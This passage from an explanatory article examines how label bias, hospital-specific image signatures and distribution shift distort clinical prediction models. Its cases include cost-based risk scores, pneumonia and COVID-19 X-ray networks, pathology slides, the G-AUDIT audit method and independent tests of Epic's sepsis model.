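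Both results hold because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage doesn't explain the gap. The team suggests other causes, including difficulties with transport, work and childcare, mistrust, and unequal treatment by doctors. A model that predicts spending accurately will therefore understate the needs of Black patients, and removing race from the inputs does not prevent this.

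The team estimated the effect on enrolment in two ways. In a simulation, it replaced healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The Black share of patients above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The team also trained new models on the hospital's data that differed only in their labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up that year. The second estimate is a more realistic guide to what a developer could achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model has to predict.

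The patients whom the cost model ranked highest accounted for 16.5% of all spending, compared with 12.1% for those whom the illness model ranked highest, so the cost label is better if a hospital wants only to find expensive patients. Cost was the industry's normal choice, and the Society of Actuaries judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted it. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was reasonable, since the programme aims partly to save money. But they argue that care management works mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and that it raises spending on primary care and help at home. On this view, total cost is a poor guide to who would benefit.

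Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if they had chosen at random among patients with similar scores and 26.9% if they had chosen those with the most predicted illness at each score.

Kusner and Loftus, commenting on the case in *The long road to fairer algorithms* (2020), argue that data alone usually can't identify the cause of such a pattern, because different causes can produce the same records. For example, low spending may mean good health or poor access to care, and a developer needs outside knowledge or an experiment to tell which.

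Researchers have since found a similar fault in the severity grade for sleep apnoea, a more clinical label than cost. Clinicians grade sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep, partly by counting the disturbances that lower blood oxygen, as measured by a pulse oximeter. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that in two American cohorts, the share of breathing disturbances that met the oxygen criterion was 21% and 20% lower in Black participants than in White ones. When the researchers scored severity by heart rate instead, they found no comparable gap. In Black participants, the heart-rate score was also associated with later cardiovascular events or death, but the oxygen score was not. The study doesn't prove that skin pigment caused the difference, but the device is the most likely explanation. A model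 trained to predict the usual severity grade would learn to underestimate the severity of apnoea in Black patients.

### Labels taken from reports and billing codes

Most large X-ray collections get their labels from software that reads the radiologist's written report. This makes it practical to label hundreds of thousands of images, but the software often misreads negation and doubt. Rafferty and Rajan give the example of a patient with lymphoma whose report found no sign of pneumonia. The software labeled the image as pneumonia because the word appeared in the report, and it also labeled the image as lung cancer.

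Two radiologists checked 120 images from each of two collections, MIMIC-CXR from Boston and CheXpert from Stanford, with 20 images for each of six labels. The same software had labeled both collections. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of labels each radiologist agreed with.

| Label | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | 85%, 80% | 85%, 75% |
| Enlarged heart | 80%, 95% | 50%, 65% |
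| Fluid around the lungs | 55%, 70% | 70%, 65% |
| Pneumonia | 45%, 40% | 35%, 15% |
| Collapsed lung | 30%, 40% | 20%, 40% |
| Lung cancer | 15%, 30% | 30%, 40% |

Overall, each radiologist agreed with between 49% and 59% of the labels. These figures don't give the error rate of the full collections, because the sample gave every label equal weight and real collections contain them in very different proportions. The individual percentages are also rough, since each is based on only 20 images.

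Some of the disagreement arises because chest X-rays are hard to read. On about a fifth of the images, one radiologist accepted the label and the other rejected it. But judging by the written reports, the software probably caused most of the errors. In CheXpert, at least one radiologist rejected the label on 70 images, and the original report was consistent with the rejection for 64 of them.

Collections also differ in how they label uncertain findings. When a radiologist writes that fluid "cannot be excluded", CheXpert labels the finding as uncertain, while ChestX-ray14, a collection from the NIH's hospital in Maryland, often labels such findings as simply present or absent. Merging the two would mix labels with different meanings. Labels assigned by experts by hand are more accurate, but collections labeled this way often have fewer than 1,000 images.

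Billing codes record only what a doctor has diagnosed, so they may miss illnesses in patients who see doctors less often. In Obermeyer's sample, Black patients averaged 4.31 outpatient visits a year and White patients 4.94, although Black patients had more active illnesses. The team counted illnesses from recorded diagnoses, so if fewer visits led to fewer diagnoses, the true gap in illness was wider than the one it reported.

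Hospitals also apply the same diagnosis code differently. Suppose city hospitals code sepsis when a doctor first suspects it, but a rural hospital does so only after an organ has begun to fail. Their combined data would then use one label for two different conditions. A model trained on the city hospitals' labels would appear to raise many false alarms at the rural hospital, although some of the patients it flagged would have early sepsis.

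### Under-recording

The harm from incomplete labels is easiest to see when nothing else goes wrong. Suppose groups A and B have 10,000 patients each, and 10% of each group is ill. Hospitals record the illness in 90% of the ill patients in A and 60% of those in B. A company trains a model that fits this data perfectly and tests it on held-out patients from the same hospitals.

| | Group A | Group B |
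|---|---|---|
| Patients who are ill | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients recorded as ill | 900 | 600 |
| Average predicted risk | 9% | 6% |
| Rate of illness in the test labels | 9% | 6% |
| True rate of illness | 10% | 10% |

The model understates the risk by a tenth in A and by four-tenths in B, but it looks perfectly calibrated because its predictions match the test labels in both groups. If hospitals miss cases at the same rate within each group whatever a patient's risk, and the tool raises an alert at a predicted risk of 10%, a patient in A gets an alert once the true risk reaches 11.1%, and a patient in B once it reaches 16.7%.

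Measured sensitivity can also be too high. Suppose the model flags 480 of hospital B's 600 recorded cases, a measured sensitivity of 80%. The 400 unrecorded cases are probably milder. If the model flags 100 of them, it has found 580 of the 1,000 ill patients, so its true sensitivity is 58%. The evaluation counts those 100 patients as false alarms.

More data of the same kind would only narrow the margin of error around B's 6%, from about 1.5 percentage points with 1,000 patients to about 0.15 with 100,000.

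Checking predictions separately for each group can lead developers to make them less accurate. If the model doesn't know which group a patient belongs to and the groups are otherwise alike, it predicts a 7.5% risk for both. Compared with the recorded labels, this prediction seems too low for A and too high for B. A developer who corrected for this would lower B's prediction from 7.5% to 6%, further from the true 10%.

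Testing at another hospital may reveal the problem but not its cause. Suppose the company trained its tool only on hospitals that record 90% of cases and then tested it at one that records 60%. The tool would predict 9% where the new hospital's records showed 6%, so it would appear to overestimate risk by half, even though its prediction is much closer to the true rate of 10%. When a model's predictions differ from a new hospital's labels, either may be wrong.

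### Checking labels against something else

To find the missing cases, a developer needs evidence from outside those records. One source is an independent reference standard, a more accurate measurement of the same thing, such as the arterial blood samples in the oximeter study. Testing everyone this way costs too much, but a modest random sample is often enough. In the example above, 9,400 patients in B have no recorded illness and 400 of them are ill. If the company examined 500 of the 9,400 at random, it would expect to find about 21 cases. In A it would expect five or six. The company could then scale up B's 21 cases to all 9,400 patients and add the 6% already on record, which gives an estimated illness rate of about 10%.

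The sample also has to include patients whom the hospital recorded as not having sepsis. If the company checked only the recorded sepsis cases, it could learn how many were wrong but not how many cases had gone unrecorded. Rafferty and Rajan included images with no recorded finding, and their radiologists rejected the "no finding" label on between 15% and 25% of them, so some patients whom the collections present as healthy probably weren't.

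Another approach is relabelling, in which experts judge the original image or notes afresh. At least two experts should judge each case independently, given how often the two radiologists disagreed. Relabelling works well when the file contains the evidence but software or a coder misread it, as with most of the rejected CheXpert labels. It works less well when nobody examined the patient properly, because an expert can't find a symptom in the notes that no one wrote down.

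Following patients over time avoids some of these problems. The apnoea researchers used later cardiovascular events and deaths to judge which severity score was more informative. Later events may reflect treatment as well as illness. They can also go unrecorded, as out-of-state deaths did in the Boston dataset, although deaths are harder to miss than mild infections.

For the sepsis tool, the company could ask two specialists to review 500 random admissions from each of the ten hospitals, including patients without a sepsis code, and check who died or returned within 30 days. At hospitals that order few tests, the company would also need blood cultures taken from a random sample of patients at admission, because a later review can't provide results for tests that nobody did.

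## How a model learns to recognise the hospital

Differences in scanners, laboratories and record-keeping can also reveal which hospital a patient's data came from. Such a trace, like the texture of a scanner's images, is called a site signature. If the disease is more common in one hospital's data than in another's, a model can use the signature as a shortcut, predicting the label from where the patient was treated instead of from signs of illness.

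### Why the shortcut lowers training error

Suppose the company's two partner hospitals each had 50,000 admissions, and hospital A recorded sepsis in 4,000 of them (8%) and hospital B in 1,000 (2%). A may treat sicker patients, or its coders may record the diagnosis more readily. The company leaves the hospital's name out of the inputs, but A's system stores temperatures to two decimal places and B's to one, so the model could still learn to tell the hospitals apart.

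Training usually adjusts a model to reduce its log loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to what actually happened. A model that predicted 5% for everyone would have an average log loss of 0.199. Predicting 8% for patients whose values have two decimal places and 2% for the rest would lower the loss to 0.188, so the model would probably learn this rule, which has nothing to do with how ill a patient is.

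The rule also works on held-out patients, because their temperatures come from the same two systems. A model that used only the number of decimal places would have an AUROC of 0.66 in the company's internal test. That figure is misleading even for A and B, because a doctor compares patients within one hospital, where the rule ranks them no better than chance. At A, for example, every patient's temperature has two decimal places.

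The rule can make the tool badly underestimate the risk of sepsis at a third hospital. Suppose a rural hospital stores temperatures to one decimal place but has as much sepsis as A. If the tool had learned the full difference between A and B, it would put every rural patient's odds of sepsis at about a quarter of what it would give the same patient at A. A patient who would score 20% at A would score less than 6% there.

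### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

The first clear demonstration came from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH's hospital in Maryland, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labeled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department. The team's labeling software also applied a looser standard to Mount Sinai's images, counting one as pneumonia if the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

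The team trained one neural network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They tested each network on held-out patients from the two hospitals and on the Indiana images, which none of the networks had trained on. The table gives the AUROC for each test.

| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
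| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals reached an AUROC of 0.931 on a test set that mixed their patients. But at each hospital separately, it did about as well as the network trained only there. Most of its apparent advantage came from ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients. To check this, the team ignored the images and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, which gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the mixed test set.

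In Indiana the combined network's AUROC fell to 0.815. When the team set the threshold to detect at least 95% of the pneumonia cases there, the network also flagged 77% of the patients without pneumonia. It still outperformed both single-hospital networks in Indiana, so the shortcut may have inflated the internal result more than it harmed the model. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the images showed pneumonia.

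The team then trained a network to identify the hospital instead of the disease. It was correct for 99.95% of the NIH test images, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana. One strong clue was the metal marker that radiology staff place in the corner of an image to show left or right. Removing the markers would not have hidden the hospital, because when the team divided 100 NIH images into 49 squares each, on average 36 of the 49 were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

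To test whether differences in pneumonia rates encouraged the shortcut, the team drew samples of 10,000 patients from each hospital. It varied how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals but kept the overall rate at 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUROC on held-out patients from both | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
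| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the pneumonia rates were equal, the internal and external results were almost identical. As the rates diverged, the internal result improved and the Indiana result tended to get worse. The error ranges for the Indiana results overlap, but the gap between internal and external results was statistically significant in all four unequal samples. This experiment is the study's strongest evidence because the team changed only the pneumonia rates and kept everything else as similar as it could.

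### COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, many research groups took their COVID-19 images from one collection and their images of other patients from another. Any consistent difference between the two collections then separated the two groups of patients perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) recreated this situation with two datasets. The first combined 408 COVID-19 images, gathered from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 images from the NIH's hospital. The second came entirely from the Valencia region of Spain, with 1,596 COVID-19 images from one collection and 96,270 other images from another.

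*Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) reports that a network trained on the first dataset had an AUROC of 0.992 on held-out images from that dataset and 0.76 on the Spanish dataset. A network trained on the Spanish dataset had an AUROC of 0.995 on held-out images from that dataset and 0.70 on the first. Nine other network designs also lost accuracy outside the dataset they were trained on.

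The team used software to highlight the pixels that most influenced each prediction. These were sometimes in the lungs, but often in the left-right markers, the edges of the image or the shoulders. To confirm that the markers affected predictions, the team swapped them between an image from a COVID-19 patient and one from a patient without it. The predicted chance of COVID-19 for the patient without it rose from about one in a million to about 50%. The COVID-19 patient's score fell, but stayed near 99%. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely changed either prediction as much.

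Cropping the images to remove the markers did not improve results on outside data. DeGrave's explanation is that the images contain many redundant shortcuts, so a network deprived of one can use another. Results did improve when the team built a third dataset, in which COVID-19 patients and comparison patients came from the same Spanish hospitals over the same period. Although it had about a twentieth as many images as the second dataset, training on it raised AUROC on the first dataset from 0.70 to 0.80.

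This worst case does not apply to every COVID-19 collection. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks designed to detect specific shortcuts, such as differences in image sharpness or contrast between patients with and without COVID-19. The networks detected both differences in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other shortcuts.

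A test at another hospital can also miss a shortcut that works in both places. In both of DeGrave and colleagues' original datasets, a higher proportion of men than women had COVID-19, and a network can infer sex from a chest X-ray. Some of the networks' accuracy in the external tests may have come from inferring sex.

### Pathology slides

Pathologists diagnose most cancers by staining a thin slice of tissue with a purple and a pink dye and examining it under a microscope. Laboratories differ in their dye recipes, staining times and slide scanners. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) looked for traces of these differences in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive that includes tumour slides from many hospitals. They studied more than 3,000 patients across six types of cancer.

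A network given a slide could identify the hospital that submitted it, with an average AUROC of 0.964 to 0.998 depending on the cancer. A network given only clinical details, such as the patient's age and the tumour's stage, averaged 0.623. The slides therefore carried much more information about the hospital than the mix of patients did. Standard methods of correcting the slides' colours lowered the AUROC only a little, and the average stayed above 0.85 for every cancer.

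The team then measured how much this affects medical predictions. It trained networks to predict 58 features, including tumour grade, gene mutations and survival, and tested each in two ways. In the ordinary test, slides from the same hospital could appear in both the training and test sets. In the stricter test, all of a hospital's slides were in the same set. AUROC averaged 0.069 lower in the stricter test. Of the 56 features the networks could predict in the ordinary test, 20 were no longer detectable in the stricter one.

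The networks could still mostly predict features that pathologists can see, such as tumour grade and subtype. In breast cancer, however, the AUROC for predicting a patient's genetic ancestry fell from 0.798 to 0.507, almost exactly chance. The hospitals served different populations, so ancestry varied widely between them, and a network that recognised the hospital could often guess the patient's ancestry.

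Shortcuts may not explain all of the loss. The stricter test also removes any real link, found at only one hospital, between a tumour's appearance and a mutation. Some of the mutations were also rare enough for chance to change the result. Even so, Howard and colleagues recommend against training and testing a model on slides from the same hospital when the outcome varies between hospitals.

### Recognising a collection from the lungs alone

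Standard networks still recognise the source of a chest X-ray after researchers remove the obvious clues. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, took 100,000 images from each of four large public collections: ChestX-ray14, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and the Spanish PadChest. They converted every image to the same format and size, cropped it to the lungs and covered the top corners with black squares. ResNet50, a network design from 2015, then identified the right collection about 99.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

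Dack and Dai then removed more of the image. With only the lungs, heart and nearby vessels visible, the network was right 99.0% of the time. With only the outlines of the organs, it was right 88.6% of the time. Shuffling all the pixels destroyed shape and texture but kept the overall mix of brightness, and accuracy fell to 62.5%. They conclude that the network relied mostly on texture and brightness, which would explain why hiding markers does so little. Rafferty and Rajan also trained a network that could tell the same four collections apart almost perfectly.

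Some of these traces may come from the way each collection was prepared for release rather than from the hospital. The creators of different collections may have reduced the images or adjusted the contrast differently, and converting the files to one format afterwards doesn't undo that. Both experiments show that the images contain information about their source, but not that a network trained to diagnose disease would use it.

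### Auditing a dataset for shortcuts

In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), from Johns Hopkins University and the FDA, propose G-AUDIT, a method for finding likely shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic model. It takes the dataset's inputs, labels and recorded attributes, such as the patient's age, the hospital or the type of scanner, and gives each attribute two scores.

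Utility measures how much an attribute reveals about the label. It is based on mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

Here A is the attribute, Y is the label, H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. In the company's data, the uncertainty about sepsis is 0.199, and it falls to 0.188 once the hospital is known. These values equal the log losses above, so the mutual information of 0.01 is the amount by which a model could reduce its training loss by recognising the hospital alone. G-AUDIT adjusts mutual information for the number of categories an attribute has, since an attribute with many categories can seem informative by chance.

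Detectability measures how well a model can predict the attribute from the inputs. The auditors train networks to do this, holding out a different part of the dataset each time until they have a prediction for every patient. They then calculate the mutual information between the predicted and true values.

A network could guess the attribute by recognising the disease. If nearly all the melanomas in a dataset came from one clinic, for example, a network could identify the clinic by spotting melanoma. The auditors therefore train separate networks for patients with and without the disease. They don't do this when the inputs lead to the outcome, as when they use vital signs to predict death, because splitting the patients by outcome could then create a false link between unrelated factors, much like Berkson's bias.

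The auditors then plot the attributes by both scores, and those high on both are the main suspects. An attribute with high utility but low detectability is less of a concern because the model can't readily detect it, and one with high detectability but no utility wouldn't help the model's predictions. The team applied the method to 25,331 skin lesion images labelled for cancer, with the following results.

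| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The top three have nothing to do with the patient. The year and the original size of an image probably indicate which clinic or camera it came from. The network could detect the original size even though the team had resized all the images to the same dimensions.

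The team also audited 5,201 passages from doctors' notes, labelled for whether the language stigmatised the patient. In two of the three tasks, the medical specialty was more informative about the label than the patient's race or sex. The third audit covered 34,386 intensive care records from an earlier version of MIMIC, with death as the label. Many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an absent temperature reading.

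Utility scores are hard to interpret on their own, so the team estimated how much a shortcut could harm a model's performance. It added an artificial mark to the inputs, such as a watermark on an image, and made the mark agree with the label to a chosen degree. It then trained a model on this data and tested it on patients for whom the mark always contradicted the label. When the mark had the same utility as the suspect attributes in the skin images, AUROC fell by about 0.2, and some attributes in the intensive care data could cause a similar drop. These are worst cases, since a real hospital's traces are unlikely to contradict the label for every patient.

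G-AUDIT can examine only recorded attributes. The team says the method would have automatically found known shortcuts, such as watermarks on X-rays, but this would require a record of which images had them or of something closely related, such as the hospital. In the skin dataset, the team also had to leave out any image with a missing attribute. The method scores attributes separately, so it could miss two that predict the label only in combination.

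The method also relies on the labels being correct, so it would not detect that a hospital had failed to record mild sepsis. Nor can it detect problems at hospitals that are absent from the data. If the company had only one partner site, every patient would have the same value for "hospital" and that attribute's utility would be zero, however badly the tool might perform elsewhere. A high score does not prove that an attribute is a shortcut. Age may score highly because older people are more likely to have the disease, so a clinician has to judge each high-scoring attribute. The scores therefore provide hypotheses to test on the finished model.

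### Shortcuts inside one hospital

A shortcut can also harm patients at the hospital that supplied the data. Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, and it classified all 6,254 test images correctly. The two areas used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's system stored the emergency images with inverted colours. The team noticed this only when looking through the images by hand. Pneumonia was present in 41.1% of the inpatient images and 32.8% of the emergency ones, so a network could learn to give emergency patients lower pneumonia scores because of the scanner.

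The patients most at risk are those who differ from most others with the same trace. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show one. A model that learned to look for drains would miss untreated patients, the ones who need the diagnosis. Since doctors everywhere use drains, a test at another hospital might not expose the fault.

Howard and colleagues found a similar pattern by ancestry. The University of Chicago was the only hospital in the breast cancer archive where most patients had African ancestry. The networks misclassified Chicago's patients of European ancestry as having African ancestry more often when slides from the same hospitals appeared in both the training and test sets than when each hospital's slides were kept in one set. Only three of the 20 Chicago patients in this comparison had European ancestry, so the size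 of the effect is uncertain.

Some shortcuts depend on patients' biology rather than on equipment. ecancer's *AI cancer tools risk shortcut learning rather than detecting true biology* reports on a study of more than 8,000 patient samples across four cancers. Models that seemed to detect mutations in the BRAF gene may instead have relied on microsatellite instability, another tumour feature that often accompanies them. Such a model would be unreliable for patients who have one without the other. Testing it on hospitals it was not trained on would not necessarily reveal this, because the two features can occur together at every hospital. In Howard's study, BRAF prediction in bowel cancer held up in this stricter test.

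The sepsis tool could fail in the same way on a maternity ward. Suppose the ward has its own blood analyser and accounts for 5,000 of the company's 100,000 admissions. Of those 5,000, 25 involved sepsis. The tool could learn to associate results from this analyser with low risk and overlook women who develop sepsis after giving birth. Even if it missed all 25 cases, its overall sensitivity would fall by only half a percentage point. The company could check the ward separately, but its test set of 20,000 admissions would contain only about five sepsis cases from the ward.

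## How accuracy changes at a hospital outside the training data

A model can lose accuracy at a new hospital even if it ignores site signatures and relies only on signs of illness. The cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Three shifts matter for the sepsis tool. A rural hospital may have a different mix of patients, a different rate of sepsis, or a different relation between inputs and outcome, so that the same temperature and blood results mean a different risk. All three can occur at once, but they affect AUROC, calibration and alarms differently.

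### A different mix of patients

Suppose a city hospital admits 5,000 patients with a 1% risk of sepsis and 5,000 with a 9% risk, while a rural hospital admits 5,000 with a 4% risk and 5,000 with a 6% risk. Each hospital has 500 sepsis cases among 10,000 admissions. A tool that has correctly learned how its inputs relate to sepsis gives every patient the right risk, so it is perfectly calibrated at both hospitals. But its AUROC is 0.71 at the city hospital and 0.55 at the rural hospital, where the patients' risks are too similar for any model with these inputs to rank them well. With an alert threshold of 5%, the tool flags 5,000 patients at each hospital, but it catches 450 of the 500 cases at the city hospital and 300 at the rural hospital.

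*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of 104 cardiovascular disease models on data from clinical trials. The median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64, and about a third of the fall came from the trial patients being more alike than those in the development data.

Accuracy also changes between the departments of one health system. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a version of the Epic Sepsis Model at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. For sepsis within the next eight hours, its AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The team's explanation is that nearly everyone in intensive care is already at high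 risk.

A new mix of patients harms calibration too if it includes kinds of people whom the training data lacked.

### A different rate of disease

If sepsis is rarer at some hospitals, but patients with sepsis look the same everywhere and so do patients without it, the tool's sensitivity, specificity and AUROC stay the same. These measures treat ill and well patients as separate groups, so the size of each group doesn't affect them. However, a smaller share of the tool's alarms are correct where sepsis is rarer. The table shows this for 1,000 patients at each of two hospitals, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

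| | 20% of patients are ill | 5% of patients are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 200 | 50 |
| Ill patients flagged | 160 | 40 |
| Well patients | 800 | 950 |
| Well patients flagged | 80 | 95 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 160 of 240 (67%) | 40 of 135 (30%) |

If the tool learned its risks at the first hospital, they are too high at the second hospital, because the odds of sepsis before a patient is examined are 1 to 19 there instead of 1 to 4. When the tool predicts a 50% risk, the actual risk is about 17%. A developer who knows the second hospital's sepsis rate can correct this by multiplying the predicted odds by 4/19.

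The rate of disease rarely changes alone, though. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, where 26% of tumours were malignant at cancer centres and 10% elsewhere. The AUROC of the models tested ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 at the cancer centres and from 0.85 to 0.93 at the others, so the patients must have differed in other ways too.

### A different relation between inputs and outcome

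The third shift is the hardest to correct. It can arise when hospitals measure lactate or code sepsis differently, or when doctors treat infection sooner. The model may then rank patients in the wrong order as well as estimate their risks wrongly, and the shift may not be detectable from the inputs alone.

EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, became less accurate in a way its AUROC didn't reveal. Van Calster and colleagues report on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that time the average predicted risk of death rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the actual death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Surgeons were apparently taking on riskier patients because care had improved, so the same inputs came to mean a lower risk. AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, even though by the end the model predicted 2.7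 times as many deaths as occurred.

The link between a clinical variable and a disease can also differ between services in the same hospital. In *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, 95.1% of clinical variables had a statistically significant link with sepsis in one hospital's emergency department, but only 37.7% did in intensive care. Lactate was the only variable with a consistent link in all nine services. Significance depends partly on the number of patients in each service, so these percentages probably exaggerate the difference. The variation between services affected the study's machine learning models less than it affected scores with fixed rules.

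In real tests, all three shifts occur together. Researchers tested one model that predicts death in hospital among COVID-19 patients on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. Van Calster and colleagues report that, in a new place, its AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.87, and the actual number of deaths anywhere from 0.23 to 1.89 times the predicted number. A hospital adopting the model might therefore find that it predicted about four times as many deaths as occurred, or only about half as many. Van Calster and colleagues consider calibration generally more fragile than ranking when a model is used in a new place.

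### The Epic Sepsis Model

In 2018, Epic Systems released a sepsis model as part of its electronic record software, which more than half of American hospitals use. Epic built the model on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 minutes.

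In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published what they called the first independent test of Epic's sepsis prediction model. They applied it retrospectively to about 38,500 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the university's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays and the AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At Michigan Medicine's alert threshold of 6, which was within Epic's suggested range, sensitivity was 33% and specificity was 83%.

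The model therefore missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18% of all patients. Only 12% of its alerts were right, so staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one with sepsis. The rarity of sepsis only partly explains this. At Michigan's rate of sepsis, more than a third of the alerts from a model with the 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity of the earlier example would have been right.

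Michigan's patients do not account for the whole fall in AUROC, because Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis and its onset differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated each case from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Michigan's team used a definition closer to that of Medicare and the US public health agency, and did not credit the model for alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh did not think Epic had made an error in its analysis.

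In a later Michigan analysis, the model's accuracy depended heavily on when its predictions were made. Its AUROC was 0.87 when the team counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), but 0.62 when the team used only data from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. Dutta and colleagues add that the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, for predictions made before treatment began. The hospital and the model were the same throughout, and the high figure came largely from predictions made after doctors had begun to act on their suspicions of sepsis.

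Epic replied that the 2021 study had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also said that a threshold of 6 suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, quotes the company's estimate that the model would have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. That is consistent with the study, which reported that the model caught 183 patients, or 7% of all sepsis cases, whom clinicians had missed.

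The argument about thresholds is partly valid for the false-alarm figure but doesn't apply to the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. With a higher threshold, the model would also have missed more than two-thirds of the cases.

The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of the same model across more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model performed worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. The researchers suggested that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients. This is mildly encouraging for the rural hospitals in the invented example, but it also suggests that results at large teaching hospitals alone are not enough to judge a model.

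### Tests of the revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that the new version adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that combines suspected infection with signs of organ failure. It also replaced the simple regression formula with a more flexible method and let each customer retrain the model on its own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still had the old one.

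Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version at four health systems that had each retrained it locally. Dutta and colleagues also tested a retrained version. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested Epic's general version, without local training, at three Boston-area hospitals. All three teams used a form of Sepsis-3. The table gives results per hospital visit, including emergency visits, with the alert threshold set to catch about 60% of cases.

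| Health system | Retrained locally | Visits | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | Yes | 32,642 | 4.1% | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | Yes | 36,211 | 6.4% | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory, Georgia | Yes | 54,420 | 3.5% | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | Yes | 103,818 | 1.8% | 0.92 | 20% |
| Mass General Brigham | Yes | 198,494 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 20% |
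| Tufts, Massachusetts | No | 31,951 | 3.3% | 0.86 | 15% |

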